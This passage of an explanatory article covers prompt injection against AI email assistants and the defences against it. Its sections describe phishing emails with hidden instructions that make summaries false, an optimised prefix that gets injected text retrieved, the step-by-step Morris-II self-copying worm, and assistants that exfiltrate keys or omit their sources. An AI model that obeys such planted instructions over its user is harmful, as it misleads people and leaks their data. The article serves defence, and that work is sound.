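Gibney's test succeeded ten times out of ten, but with the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, set to zero. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the ten runs are close to a single test and aren't a reliable measure of the success rate. Gibney also used only one email and one model, and didn't test the hiding and the instruction separately. The experiment does show that a false summary can look entirely normal, and a reader would have had to open the email to find the mistake.

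### Phishing mail for two readers

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported real phishing emails aimed at both a person and an assistant. Infosecurity Magazine describes one that had a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and gave the password in the message. The email also contained hidden instructions telling an assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. A recipient who had ignored the email might then open it because of the summary.

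In another example, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction to list changing a supplier's payment details as one of the user's priority tasks. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that the attacker wanted the assistant to present the fraudulent request as its own recommendation, not just repeat it.

Barracuda's findings are evidence that criminals have started to try this, but not that it works. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Arntz names an assistant that followed the instructions. Arntz adds that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the tool prepares the email.

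Hidden text in an email may be aimed at spam filters rather than an assistant. Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible Unicode characters because attackers can use them to hide instructions. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*, the number of matches rose sharply on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for three months. But the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an assistant. About 96% of the matches fitted a phishing pattern in which senders put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to get them past spam filters.

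### How the text reaches later answers

A false summary can affect more than one decision. If Nora asks for a summary and then a draft reply in the same chat, the summary becomes part of the prompt for the draft. If she forwards the summary to the finance director, the stranger's claims arrive in an email from Nora, and the director's assistant may treat them as internal information.

The original email also stays in Nora's mailbox, and an assistant may retrieve it for a later question, as in EchoLeak. Deleting the email stops the attack, unless the assistant has already saved the instructions in its permanent memory, as Copilot did in CoSnitch. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, makes this distinction between attacks that rely on retrieval to persist and attacks that don't.

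An attacker who relies on retrieval needs the email to outrank all the legitimate messages on the same subject. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary injected text never appeared in the search results for natural questions in eleven large document collections. They solved this by adding a short string of tokens to the beginning of the text. If *q* is the user's question, *d* the attacker's instructions and *E* the embedding model, they look for the string *x* that maximises

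*f*(*x*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* + *d*)),

where sim is the cosine similarity and *x* + *d* is the string followed by the instructions. A program generates random strings, keeps those with the highest scores and generates new ones that resemble them. It needs to see only the embeddings, not the inside of the model. Retrieval then succeeded almost every time with eight embedding models, at a cost of as little as $0.21 per question.

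In one test, a single email made GPT-4o steal login keys more than 80% of the time when the user asked about a common subject. That attack took data out, but an attacker could put the same string before an instruction to change a figure. The attacker has to predict the question roughly and use the right embedding model, and Aim's researchers didn't know which one Copilot used.

### Drafts that copy themselves

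A reply can also carry an injection to someone else's assistant. The worm that Greshake and colleagues tested in 2023 relied on the assistant to forward the attacker's email. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an attack called Morris-II that puts the instructions into the replies themselves.

1. The attacker sends an email that tells the model to copy the instructions into whatever it writes.
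2. The assistant stores the email and later retrieves it as background for a reply to someone else.
3. The model includes the instructions in the reply, possibly with private details from the mailbox.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process starts again.

Cohen and colleagues tested this in a closed system with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* notes that Cohen's team didn't try it on a publicly available email assistant and that nobody had seen it used in a real attack.

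A rough calculation shows when such a worm would spread. Suppose a compromised assistant writes to *k* new people, and a share *s* of them have assistants with the same weakness. On average it then compromises

*R* = 0.2 × *k* × *s*

further assistants. If *k* is 20 and one recipient in ten is vulnerable, *R* is 0.4 and the worm dies out. If half are vulnerable, *R* is 2 and the number of new victims doubles with each round. The calculation assumes that the users send every draft without noticing the added text, so the real figure would probably be lower for an assistant that waits for approval.

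The copying also makes the worm easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that flags suspicious similarity between what the assistant reads and what it writes. It caught every malicious message in their tests and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of the others. An attacker might evade the detector by having each assistant reword the instructions.

More recent worms can spread without email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that spreads between different kinds of agent software through saved files, which remain after a session ends. Unlike Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot in Word, it doesn't need a person to start each step.

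### Why checks on actions don't catch false text

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent restrict what an assistant can do with its tools. To summarise Nora's mail, the assistant needs permission to read it and show her the result. It needs no further permission to give her a false summary, so a reference monitor that checked every request and every saved file would find nothing to block.

Narisetty and colleagues write that preventing this harm was explicitly not a goal of CaMeL. CaMeL keeps a stranger's text out of the assistant's plan, but the plan's last step is to show Nora whatever the quarantined model wrote. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more agent-written text.

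*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes it too. Before each tool call, the defence runs the agent again with any instructions in the outside text weakened. If the agent no longer makes the call, the outside text probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks the call. No fixed attack succeeded in the paper's tests, and adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with at least 29.5% for the other defences in that test. But when the agent only shows an answer on a screen, AttriGuard has no tool call to compare. The paper also leaves out attacks that affect only text, such as one that makes an assistant write a biased review of a research paper, so its results don't show whether AttriGuard stops false summaries.

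Drafts have the same problem. The warehouse's seller could hide a sentence in an email that makes Nora's assistant draft a reply agreeing to a non-refundable €200,000 deposit. The reply would go to the right person and contain no secrets, so a rule about who may read the data would allow it. FIDES could require Nora's approval because an outsider's text had influenced the draft, but it couldn't show her which sentence was wrong.

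### Removing text that people can't see

Gibney recommends giving the model only the text the user would see. This would have stopped Forcepoint's own attack and the one on Gemini. Even comparing the length of the visible text with that of the full text would have revealed that nearly half of Forcepoint's email was invisible.

Doing this for every email is harder because senders can hide text in many ways. Barracuda found instructions in HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, Base64 code and zero-width characters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes phishing emails that combined several methods, so the text stayed hidden even if security software undid one. The senders were hiding filler text from human readers, but the same trick would work for instructions. Arntz quotes the developer Apollo Raines, who thinks every vendor should remove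 hidden text but expects an "arms race" over new ways to hide it.

A program could avoid much of this by taking a picture of the displayed message and reading the text from it. Microsoft mentions this method for finding phishing words split by invisible characters. It doesn't require a list of hiding tricks, but the program still has to decide whether a person would notice very small or pale letters. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, asked IT Brew what would happen if an attacker used grey text instead of white, or put a visible command in a 20-page email. A filter for hidden text wouldn't remove the visible command, and the user might never see it, since people ask for summaries of long emails to avoid reading them.

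### Sources and exact quotations

Figueroa suggests letting users ask why a line is in a summary and see where it came from. For the false Gemini warning, they would have seen the hidden instruction. An ordinary program would have to record the sources, because a model under an attacker's control may omit them, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

A reference to the right email isn't enough to expose a false amount. In Forcepoint's test, the same email contained both the true and the false amounts, so a correct reference would have appeared beside the false amount. Nora would have had to open the email and compare the figures to notice the error. If the reference had linked to the exact passage, clicking on €46,200 would have shown her that the amount wasn't on the page.

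References also can't reveal an omission. If an injection makes the assistant leave out the finance director's message, the summary has no sentence about it to reference. A program could add a list below the summary, without involving the model, that gives the sender and subject of all forty messages, but Nora would still have to read it.

A program could copy amounts, dates and account numbers from the email and let the model write only the words around them. This prevents the model from making up a figure, but the program must copy from the visible text, because Forcepoint's false amount was also in the email's code. The model could still pick the wrong figure. An email about the warehouse might contain last year's price, an offer and a counter-offer, and an injection could make the model present last year's price, accurately copied, as the current one.

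### Marking what came from a stranger

The Gemini warning was convincing because it looked like Google's own text. Figueroa proposes visibly separating what the assistant writes from what it takes from an email. If the warning had appeared under the sender's name, with a note that the sender was outside the company, fewer people would probably have believed it.

The application can do this reliably only if it knows which message each sentence came from. If the model reads all forty messages at once, any sentence in the summary may contain a stranger's claim, so the whole summary needs the same mark. Nora would see that mark every week and soon ignore it. Summarising each message in a separate prompt, as in the map-reduce pattern, would allow more precise marks.

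A mark is also only as reliable as the sender information it relies on. A phishing email Barracuda analysed had the same address as sender and recipient and looked like internal correspondence. An assistant that relied on the address alone would have told the recipient that they had sent the message themselves.

None of these measures stops a false statement in an email's visible text. Suppose a fraudster takes over the seller's email account and tells Nora that the company's bank details have changed. The message contains no hidden text and no instruction to the assistant. The reference leads to the right email, the account number matches the one in the email, and the mark correctly shows the seller's address. The assistant can help a little by writing "the seller asks you to use a new account" instead of "use the new account", so Nora can see whose claim it is.

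Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. That person needs information that didn't come from the email. Someone who approves the new account based on the summary is relying on the fraudster's word. They could reach the real supplier by calling the number in last year's contract.
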